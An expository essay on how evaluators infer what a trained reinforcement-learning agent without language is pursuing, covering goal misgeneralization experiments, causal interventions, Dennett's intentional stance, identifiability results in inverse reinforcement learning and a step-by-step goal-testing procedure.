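# Inferring what a non-language agent is pursuing by changing its environment

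## What it means to say that a trained policy has a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot. Its designers reward it for doing a chosen task well and hope that, once trained, it will still pursue that task in environments it hasn't encountered. Sometimes it skilfully pursues something else. Many such agents have no language, so an evaluator can't ask them what they are trying to do. Researchers therefore deliberately change an agent's surroundings and observe how its behaviour changes. How much such a test can show depends partly on what it means for a program to have a goal, which philosophers have debated since at least the 1970s.

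### A mouse, a maze and a piece of cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to steer a cartoon mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. At each step, the network receives an image of the maze and outputs a move. An agent's policy is the rule by which it turns observations into actions; here, the policy is the network with its learned parameters. The reward function, R: S × A × S → ℝ, assigns a number to each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows, and training pushes the policy to increase this score. In this game, the reward comes from reaching the cheese. Training consists of playing many mazes and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to make moves that led to more reward more likely. A generator produces new mazes, so memorising one route does not help.

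The original game puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues changed only this, keeping the cheese in the upper right corner throughout training. They then tested the agent in mazes with the cheese at random spots again. The agent ignored the cheese and competently navigated to the upper right corner. The mazes an agent meets in training form the training distribution, those it meets afterwards form the test distribution, and a difference between the two is a distribution shift.

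The reward was correct and came from the cheese throughout training. But a reward function affects a policy only through the situations that come up in training. In every training maze, a cheese-seeking policy and a corner-seeking policy make the same moves and collect the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either. Which one emerges depends on which is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect a policy to learn a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features than the intended objective, or when it provides more frequent feedback along the way.

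The link between the cheese and the corner need not be exact. In a further experiment, they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer guaranteed reaching the cheese. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. They compare this with evolution, which selected for descendants and produced humans who mostly care about things like food and love. The comparison makes the pattern easier to believe, but the evidence for it is the maze result.

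The intended goal is what the designers wanted the agent to pursue, here the cheese. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for much the same behaviour in training but not everywhere else, such as heading for the upper right corner. The behavioural objective is the goal that the agent's behaviour in new situations appears to serve, and for this mouse it seems to be the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal after a distribution shift. Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for the reward function itself. The reward function matches the intended goal here because the reward comes from the cheese, but designers can also write a reward function that doesn't match what they want, which is a separate problem from goal misgeneralization.

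Sometimes the designers have not fully settled the intended goal either. In another version of the maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to get there. That is an error only if the designers meant "lines" rather than "yellow things", and the training reward was consistent with both.

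### The evaluator's position

An evaluator usually starts from a frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change. If the mouse kept learning during the test, it might well discover the cheese, and the test would then measure how fast it learns instead of what training had left it pursuing. A frozen policy can still have memory. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) studies agents whose networks carry an internal state from one step to the next, so an agent's actions can depend on what it saw earlier in the same episode.

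An evaluator usually also has a simulator. Déletang and colleagues describe one that can reset an episode, rewind it, or start a new branch halfway through. An analyst can also use it to force events that the agent would never bring about, such as a tile of lava appearing beside the agent. All randomness in the agent and its environment comes from a single seed, so an episode replays exactly when the seed is fixed. If the analyst then changes one thing and runs the episode again, any difference in behaviour comes from that change. Their analyst treats the agent as a black box and has no information from whoever trained it.

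The evaluator cannot get an answer in words, which limits how specifically the agent's goal can be described. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) notes that a diner can ask for a two-egg mushroom omelet and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, and wonders how anyone could ascribe so specific a desire to a creature that never said so. He adds that language also makes people sound more specific than they are. For an agent that only outputs moves, evaluators should expect coarser descriptions, such as "the corner" or "yellow things". Some recent work studies agents that do use language. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts a language model in a grid world and compares its behaviour with both its internal beliefs and the true state of the grid. A network that outputs only compass moves or motor commands gives an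 evaluator nothing comparable to read or question, whatever such answers are worth.

### Observing and intervening

Most of the methods in this field rely on a distinction from causal inference between observing an event and making it happen. P(X | Y) is the probability of X given that one has observed Y. P(X | do(Y)) is the probability of X when someone intervenes to make Y happen, overriding whatever normally causes it. For example, a storm is more likely when one observes a falling barometer, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of a storm.

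Déletang and colleagues apply this to a T-shaped maze with a floor of sand or grass and a reward pill at the end of one arm. They trained agent A only in mazes where sand floors had the pill on the left and grass floors had it on the right. They trained agent B in all four combinations of floor and pill position. They then observed both agents in the two kinds of maze used to train A. When the pill was on the left, each agent went left with probability 0.996. On this evidence, both appeared to be pursuing the pill.

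The analysts then set the pill's position themselves, independently of the floor. When they placed the pill on the left, agent B still went left with probability 0.996, but agent A's probability of going left fell to 0.536, close to chance. When they set the floor instead, A's choice followed the floor almost perfectly (0.996 and 0.987 for the two floor types), while B's probabilities were near one half.

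The arithmetic behind the drop is short. Let T be the arm the agent chooses, R the pill's position and F the floor. Observation gives

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)

and intervention gives

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f).

The two sums differ only in their last factor. In the mazes A knew, a pill on the left always came with sand, so the first sum includes only sand, where A goes left. The second sum weights each floor by its overall share, about half. On grass A mostly goes right even when the pill is on the left, so the average is near one half. The second sum also requires a figure for a left-hand pill on grass, and somebody has to build that maze because it never occurs on its own.

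Moving the cheese away from the corner is the same kind of intervention. Such an intervention can show that B's choice depends on where the pill is and that A's hardly does. It can't show what A's choice depends on instead, which Déletang and colleagues warn can be much harder to find. The finding about B is still only a claim about causes, and saying that B is pursuing the pill also requires a standard for ascribing goals.

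### Dennett's intentional stance

Most of this work takes its standard for saying that a policy has a goal, openly or not, from Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) takes as its first example a chess computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. The opponent could work it out from the machine's circuitry and the laws of physics (the physical stance), or from its program, assuming the program runs as written (the design stance). Neither is practical with a good chess machine. It is more practical to ask which move would be most rational, given the rules, the position and the aim of winning. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People do the same with animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, people expect it to go to the cheese, and they don't need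 a theory of mouse brains to make that prediction.

Under the standard in Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), an evaluator may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour, and the system then counts as intentional "whatever its innards". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure, in which a decision is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming the system is optimising for that outcome predicts the decision well. This measures how far the system is optimising any goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from observed behaviour to identify which goal it is optimising.

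One objection to this standard is that it would attribute goals to everything. Dennett raises it himself with the example of a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This story correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but Dennett replies that it adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. MacDermott and colleagues meet a formal version of the same problem. Any deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if its goal can be "do exactly what this policy does". They avoid this by scoring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. An evaluator should probably do the same, and fix the candidate goals before seeing the behaviour they are meant to predict.

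A subtler difficulty is that we can infer a system's desires from its behaviour only by assuming something about its beliefs. The mouse that goes to the upper right corner may be after the corner itself, or it may be after cheese and "believe" that cheese is always there. Dennett's default is to credit a system with the relevant truths its experience has made available, and the cheese is visible on the screen, so the second reading needs some special explanation. One possibility is that the network might not register cheese anywhere but in the corner. Langosco and colleagues allow for something similar in another of their games, where the agent may fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place.

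Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it only records how well a formal model fits a system. They support this by asking how specific a mouse's goal is, such as whether it wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it would go for cream cheese, and whether it would still go if it could only eat the cheese later. They also note that in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese optimally.

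Dennett had considered the "eye of the beholder" charge and rejected it. He says that people can choose whether to take the stance, but that how well it works is "perfectly objective". He accepts that two rival interpretations may sometimes work about equally well, and considers that an objective fact too. The two positions seem closer than the titles suggest. Choosing a list of candidate goals is partly a matter of taste, but once the list and a set of test mazes are fixed, how well each goal predicts the policy's moves is not. An evaluator could also try out several of the questions about grain in a simulator, though nobody could try them all.

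The smaller an agent is, the more likely it is that several goals fit its behaviour equally well. Dennett observes that a thermostat's control unit could regulate the water level in a tank just as well, so it hardly matters whether we say that it "wants" warmth. As a system gains more connections to the world, fewer interpretations fit it. A maze agent with a handful of moves is much more like a thermostat than a human, so we should expect more than one goal to fit it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical paper, is more sceptical still. It holds that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be separated in principle.

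### The rival view: a goal inside the system

Other philosophers think prediction is the wrong test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, the representational theory of mind holds that having a belief or desire means standing in a certain relation to a mental representation. Jerry Fodor took this relation to be computational. Applied to the maze, the theory implies that the mouse has the corner as its goal only if something in the network represents the corner and helps steer the mouse there. Some AI researchers look for goals inside the network. In 2024, for example, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activations.

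Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for a goal inside the network. Different networks can implement the same goal in different ways, so a detector that works on one may fail on another. An agent need not represent its whole goal either; for example, a mouse can search for cheese while registering only that it wants something yellow. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence against looking inside an agent, since a researcher studying a maze policy would normally examine its activations as it runs, not the raw weights of many unrelated networks. A mouse study they cite is a bigger problem for the representational view. Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) found brain activity that tracks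 an animal's progress through a task, and Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that such a mouse need not represent the goal itself to reach it.

Dennett's own answer is that people confuse two claims. The first is that behaviour has a real pattern, which we describe when we talk about beliefs and desires. The second is that a matching pattern inside the head produces the pattern in behaviour. He thought some version of the second claim would probably turn out to be true of people, but one can doubt it without doubting the first.

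An evaluator with a frozen policy and a simulator can support only the first claim. They can report that "it goes to the upper right corner" predicted the mouse's behaviour better than "it goes to the cheese" across the mazes they tried, and they can forecast its route in similar mazes. This does not establish that the network contains the corner as a goal, or that the pattern will hold everywhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well behaviour alone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even assuming that a model of the world guides it. A poor score does not show that the policy has no goal, because, as MacDermott and colleagues stress, the evaluator may have measured the wrong variable.

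People who accept the behavioural standard still disagree about how much it establishes. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends the intentional stance as a way to describe AI systems precisely "without exaggerated philosophical claims". *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, that is good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. Both views lead to the same predictions about which way the mouse will turn.

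On the representational view, the same test results are only indirect evidence of a goal. To claim that the policy has the corner as its goal, an evaluator would have to find the internal state that represents the corner and, ideally, show that altering it sends the mouse somewhere else. Déletang and colleagues note that analysts can intervene on an agent's internal state, though they limit their own experiments to its environment and behaviour. Studying the internal state would help explain what produces the behaviour, and might support a conclusion that holds up better under distribution shift. MacDermott and colleagues agree that methods based on the network's internals have that advantage, but in 2024 they still judged behavioural methods more tractable.

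## What watching alone leaves undecided, and how inverse reinforcement learning differs

An evaluator can't always learn what a frozen policy is pursuing by watching it for longer. More watching would not have shown whether the mouse in the maze was pursuing the cheese or the corner, because the cheese was always in the corner during training. Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

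In a much smaller version of that game, we can calculate how much an evaluator learns from watching. This version is a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3, and at each step it moves towards its goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. The evaluator has two candidate goals, "coin" and "right end", and initially considers them equally likely.

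With the coin in cell 5, both goals lie to the right, so the probability of two steps right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under both "coin" and "right end". An observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it. Here that ratio is 1, so the odds remain 1 to 1 no matter how many runs we watch.

Now the evaluator moves the coin to cell 1 and changes nothing else. Under "coin", two steps right would mean two mistakes in a row, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Under "right end", the probability is still 0.81. If the agent takes two steps right, even odds become 81 to 1 for "right end", or a probability of about 98.8%. Two steps left would be equally strong evidence for "coin". One step each way has probability 0.18 under both goals and so favors neither, which is why the evaluator should plan on more than one run.

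The figure of 81 depends on how reliably we assume the agent steps towards its goal. If it did so with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, two steps right would have probability 0.36 under "right end" and 0.16 under "coin", and the odds would be only 2.25 to 1. Any inference from behaviour to a goal needs an assumption about the agent's competence. Most of the theory on what such inferences can establish comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

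### From behaviour to a reward function

Ng and Russell (2000) set out the basic problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer knows the environment and the agent's policy, assumes that the policy is optimal, and tries to infer the reward. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, teaching a machine by demonstration and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

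Write R for the reward, as a list with one number per state. Let P_a be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and let P_π be the same table when the agent follows its policy π. Future rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The value V of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. It satisfies V = R + γP_πV, and solving for V gives (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. A policy is optimal exactly when switching to another action for one step never leads to better states on average, so P_πV must be at least as large as P_aV in every state. Putting the two together gives the optimality condition:

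(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R is the only unknown in the condition, which is therefore a set of linear inequalities, and any R that satisfies them explains the behaviour. For a corridor agent that always steps right and stays in cell 5 once it gets there, the reward lists (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) all satisfy the condition. The all-zero list makes the left-hand side zero, so it satisfies the condition for every policy in every environment, and any behaviour is optimal under it.

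Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They address it by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The version in Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds up, over all states, the gap in value between the agent's action and the next best one, then subtracts a penalty on the size of the rewards, which favours lists that are mostly zeros. With a modest penalty, this rule does not select the all-zero list. But the rule reflects which explanations the observer prefers, and nothing the agent did supports one of the lists that fit its behaviour over another.

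### Agents that make mistakes

Real demonstrators are not optimal. The corridor agent steps the wrong way one time in ten, and a single such step contradicts every reward under which stepping right is strictly better. Researchers therefore usually replace the optimal policy with a soft-optimal one, a model of an imperfect agent that chooses better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ(s, a′)).

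Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. The parameter β describes how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach those of an optimal agent. With two actions, the probability of choosing each one depends only on β times the difference between their Q-values. If an agent in a corridor steps towards its goal with probability 0.9, that product is ln 9, or about 2.2.

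There are two common versions of this model. In the Boltzmann-rational version, Q assumes that the agent will act optimally after the current step. In the maximum causal entropy version, Q allows for later mistakes too:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + (γ/β) log Σ_a′ exp(βQ(s′, a′))].

The second version is the basis of maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed starting in 2008. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call the causal form the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

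In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the observer first chooses some features of the agent's runs, such as how often the agent touches the coin. The algorithm then looks for the most random policy, as measured by entropy, that matches the agent's average on each feature. Choosing the most random policy avoids assumptions that the averages don't require. The resulting policy is soft-optimal for a weighted sum of the features, which serves as the estimated reward.

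In the corridor, suppose the observer uses two features, "is at the coin" and "is in cell 5". While the coin stays in cell 5, these features always have the same value, so the data can fix the sum of their weights but not how that sum is split between them. The algorithm may return equal weights, but that split would come from the method rather than from the agent's behavior.

### Rewards that choices cannot tell apart

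Even an observer who knows the agent's policy in every state can't recover a unique reward. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, and neither does adding a constant to every reward in a task that never ends. In the soft-optimal model, doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same policy, so the observer can learn the scale of the rewards only by assuming a value for β.

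Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a less obvious case in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential on each move:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. Let the potential Φ of each corridor cell be its number, with γ = 0.9. Stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 then adds 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 to the reward, and stepping back adds 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3. Anyone reading the new reward function would conclude that the agent likes moving right. But when the discounted extras are summed over an endless run, the later potentials cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every route from the same start gets the same total extra, so the agent has no reason to choose differently. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that apart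 from potential shaping and positive rescaling, no change to the reward is guaranteed to leave the best behavior unchanged in every environment, though some other changes do so in particular environments.

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguities of this kind from those that an experiment could remove. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent, because subtracting 1 from each number in the first and dividing by 3 gives the second. They call the ambiguity between equivalent rewards representational unidentifiability, and they also include the all-zero reward in this category, since no amount of evidence can exclude it. They argue, plausibly, that a difference in units is superficial. Potential shaping would belong in this category too, but they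 attach rewards to states alone, which rules it out.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one observed. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x in a grid. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also find another square, y, rewarding to a lesser degree. Adding walls to the grid can show which is true. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which also shows roughly how much it values y relative to x. The ambiguity between "coin" and "right end" is also experimental.

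*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), shows how much each kind of behaviour leaves undecided about the reward. An optimal policy reveals only which actions are best in each state. A soft-optimal policy with a known β reveals more, because how often the agent picks a worse action shows how much worse that action is. This determines the reward except for potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keep the average the same. An agent that makes mistakes can therefore reveal more than a perfect one, provided its mistakes follow the soft-optimal formula.

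These results assume that the observer knows the agent's policy in every state. An observer who only watches the agent's runs learns nothing about situations the agent never reaches, and Skalse and colleagues show that if the agent is soft-optimal, the reward in those situations can take any value. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to continuous states and actions, where rewards are again identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes in cases that never occur.

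For a proxy goal, the ambiguity comes entirely from situations the agent never visits. If each state of the corridor is defined by the agent's cell and the coin's cell, there are 25 states. Only five of them occur while the coin stays in cell 5, and the rewards for "coin" and "right end" are identical in those five. They differ only among the other 20. Moving the coin lets an evaluator observe some of those states. It doesn't resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, but an evaluator who wants to forecast behaviour rarely needs to resolve it, since shaped rewards make the same choices optimal.

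Skalse and colleagues use a general test for whether an ambiguity matters, which is whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer to the question at hand. These rewards usually lead to the same optimal policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but they may not if the environment changes. In one of their theorems, the learned reward can imply almost anything about actions whose consequences differ between the two environments. The theorem holds only for rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself, so it's less general than it first appears. Still, goal misgeneralization is a problem of changed environments, so an evaluator can't assume that a reward fitted in training will carry over.

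### Goals and errors

So far the observer has known how the agent turns a reward into actions, whether optimally or with a known rate of error. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p, which takes the reward and outputs a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

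Their first theorem has a one-line proof. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. In the corridor, an agent that wants the coin but can only head right behaves exactly like an agent that wants the right end and plans well. Moving the coin won't tell them apart. The agent's success in training won't either, because both agents would have done equally well there.

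A natural reply is that the first story is contrived, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity makes matters worse. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they construct three explanations that need little more than a description of the policy itself:

- The agent wants nothing and follows the policy out of habit.
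- Its reward is for doing whatever the policy does, and it greedily collects that reward.
- It dislikes doing what the policy does, and always picks the action it likes least.

A realistic account of a person's desires and biases would take a longer program than any of these. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so describing an agent as pursuing a goal well is about as simple as describing it as pursuing the opposite goal as badly as possible. They conclude that the observer must make assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation can supply.

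I don't think this makes goal testing hopeless, because the rival explanations all produce the same policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the full policy and can predict every action. They are concerned with a machine that infers what a human wants and then acts on it, where the difference between a goal and its opposite is enormous. This ambiguity matters much less to an evaluator who only wants to forecast the agent's next moves. It matters again when the evaluator wants to know why an agent missed the coin, because an agent that wants something else needs a different fix from one that can't go left.

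### What more environments can settle

Changing the agent's environment can resolve experimental unidentifiability. Amin and Singh analyze the best case, in which the experimenter can give the agent any transition probabilities on a fixed set of d states and sees its optimal policy each time. They prove that, unless the true reward is constant, the experimenter can recover it to within ε using a number of experiments that grows only as log(d/ε). Rewards are scaled so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1.

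The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it values more. One experiment can test all the pairs at once and halve the list of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. Next, in each remaining state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's value, and does this for all the remaining states in parallel. For five states and a precision of 0.01, finding the best state takes three experiments, finding the worst takes three, and the gambles take seven, for a total of 13.

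Amin and Singh consider such an experimenter unrealistic, since no arrangement of walls will let an agent cross a maze in one step. They also study an experimenter with a limited set of environments, and give an algorithm for choosing among them. Their simulations show how inaccurate an estimate from a single environment can be. In 10 × 10 grids, they gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest 0. When they estimated the rewards from a single maze, even the best of 100 random mazes left an error of more than 5 for at least one square.

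Later theorems ask for fewer environments but assume soft-optimal agents. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from a formula for every reward that fits a single soft-optimal policy:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

T gives the transition probabilities, and v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Choosing v fixes the reward, but the policy gives no information about which v is right. In a corridor of five cells with two actions, the reward has ten numbers and the policy supplies only five independent probabilities, so five numbers remain free.

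If a second agent has the same reward but faces different transition probabilities or discounts the future differently, its policy gives a second formula for R, with its own unknown v. Setting the two formulas equal produces a system of linear equations. Cao and colleagues prove that the two agents' policies determine the reward up to an added constant if the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing", which means roughly that only a constant v can satisfy both sets of equations. They rule out potential shaping by requiring that the reward depend only on the state and action and be the same in both environments.

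Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a numerical test. They stack the transition tables of both environments into one matrix and compute its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For a pair of five-cell corridors, the matrix is 10 × 10 and must have rank 9. The test extends to three or more experts, but it is unreliable when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, because small errors can change the rank.

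Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when the environment contains an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, such as the weather. A coin that stays where the evaluator put it meets that definition. The agent may "prefer" worlds with the coin on the left, but it can't move the coin, so its behaviour can't be evidence of that preference. By this standard the corridor agent's reward is unidentifiable. Moving the coin once can still give odds of 81 to 1 between the two goals the evaluator cares about, because choosing between a few named goals is much easier than recovering a whole reward function.

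*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) connects the ambiguity in inferred rewards to econometrics, where the same problem arose in inferring people's preferences from their choices over time. Much of the recent theory aims to recover less than the full reward function. Some researchers pick one representative from the rewards that fit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a least-squares solution, while *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours rewards with a sparse or otherwise simple structure. This makes the answer unique but no more likely to be the agent's goal. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which deals with several interacting players, instead looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one. Rolland and colleagues similarly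 give conditions under which data from two environments are enough to train an optimal agent for a third, even if the reward remains ambiguous.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) comes closest to the evaluator's problem. It proves that one environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback, because the possible runs may not differ separately in every feature relevant to the reward. In the corridor with a fixed coin, any two runs that differ in time spent at the coin differ equally in time spent at the right end.

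### How goal testing differs

Interventional goal testing, which the evaluator did by moving the coin, uses much of the same mathematics as IRL but usually has a different purpose.

| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Interventional goal testing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate a reward function, often to train another agent with it | Find out which candidate goal a trained policy appears to pursue |
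| Whose behaviour | A demonstrator's, often a human expert's | A frozen policy's, which may serve a proxy goal |
| Assumed competence | Optimal or soft-optimal wherever the observer watches | Good in training, uncertain after a change |
| What varies | Often nothing; in some work the dynamics, the discount factor or the expert | A chosen feature of the surroundings, such as the coin's position |
| Success | A reward that reproduces the behaviour, or equals the true one up to harmless changes | Rival goals make different predictions, and one of them predicts the new behaviour well |

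The theorems above don't carry over directly, mainly because of the difference described in the row on competence. Amin and Singh, Cao and colleagues, and Rolland and colleagues all assume that behaviour is optimal or soft-optimal in each environment. This is roughly true of people, since a driver finds another way when a road closes. A frozen policy can't learn anything new, and it may have no useful response to dynamics it never met in training. If the evaluator rearranged the corridor so that stepping left carried the agent to cell 5, an agent that wanted cell 5 might go on stepping right, and an evaluator who assumed optimality would then infer a different goal. Retraining the agent in the new environment would restore its competence, but it could also give the agent a new goal, in which case the two policies would no longer share a reward. This is a good reason to prefer small changes,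 such as moving a coin, that leave the agent's skills usable.

The row on variation describes common practice rather than a difference in principle. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier IRL work used data from a single fixed environment. But when Amin and Singh explain why an observer might control the environment, their example is a psychologist who watches a mouse in a series of mazes. This is essentially goal testing, though they don't call it that. Cao and colleagues want to identify rewards to predict what agents will do in a changed environment, which is also an evaluator's aim.

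The tools overlap as well. MacDermott and colleagues adapt the maximum causal entropy model for their measure of goal-directedness. Langosco and colleagues define a probability distribution over an agent's possible behavioural objectives, given a run τ:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R).

P(R) is the probability of each reward before the test, and P(τ | R) is the probability of the run if the agent is pursuing that reward. For P(τ | R), they suggest the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a run grows exponentially with its total reward. This is Bayesian IRL applied to a trained network in an environment that the experimenters changed on purpose. The corridor calculation has the same form, but with two candidate rewards and a fixed error rate instead of the exponential formula.

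Such a calculation can compare only the rewards someone has listed. Langosco and colleagues point out that their CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, though their further experiments favoured "move right" over "move to the wall". If the corridor had a wall like that beside cell 5, "wall" would be favoured over "coin" by the same 81 to 1 as "right end" is, and no position of the coin would distinguish "wall" from "right end".

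## Listing rival goals and changing one feature at a time

To tell whether the agent is pursuing the wall or the right end of the corridor, an evaluator would have to move the wall instead of the coin. They would do this only if they had thought of the wall as a possible goal, so testing starts with a list of candidate goals.

Déletang and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, worked through six small examples of how to get from a list to a conclusion. Their analysts first try an agent out in a few test environments to learn which questions are worth asking. They then write down which features might cause which behaviour, estimate the probabilities from simulated runs, and check their conclusions in the simulator. One example is the T-shaped maze in which the floor always matched the pill's side during agent A's training. For that maze, the steps are:

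1. Find the features that coincide with reward in training. Here they are the pill's position and the floor type.
2. Write each feature as a goal that predicts moves, such as "go to the pill" or "go to the side that matches this floor".
3. Draw a graph of what causes what, including anything that links the features to each other.
4. Choose a change on which the goals predict different moves, such as a left-hand pill on the floor that used to go with right-hand pills.
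5. Let chance decide in which runs to make the change.
6. Run matched episodes, which are alike in everything except the change.
7. Estimate how far the change shifts the agent's choices, and how uncertain that estimate is.
8. Try to break the goal that predicted best, and look for new goals if none predicted well.

### Finding what coincided with reward

An evaluator who has the program that generated the training mazes can read off which features never varied and which varied together. With recorded data, they can measure the overlap. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, use the normalised mutual information between a feature u that matters for the task and a feature v that doesn't:

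Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

H is a feature's entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its value, and I is the number of those questions settled by knowing the other feature. In agent A's mazes, the pill's side and the floor type take one question each, and each can be inferred from the other, so Ī = 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1, the maximum. Suppose the trainers had instead used two sets of mazes, each with its own four floor patterns and its own four pill positions, in every combination. Each feature would then take three questions, and knowing the floor would settle only one about the pill, namely which set the maze came from. Ī would fall to 2/6, or one third. The floor would predict the pill's position less well, but it would still belong on the list.

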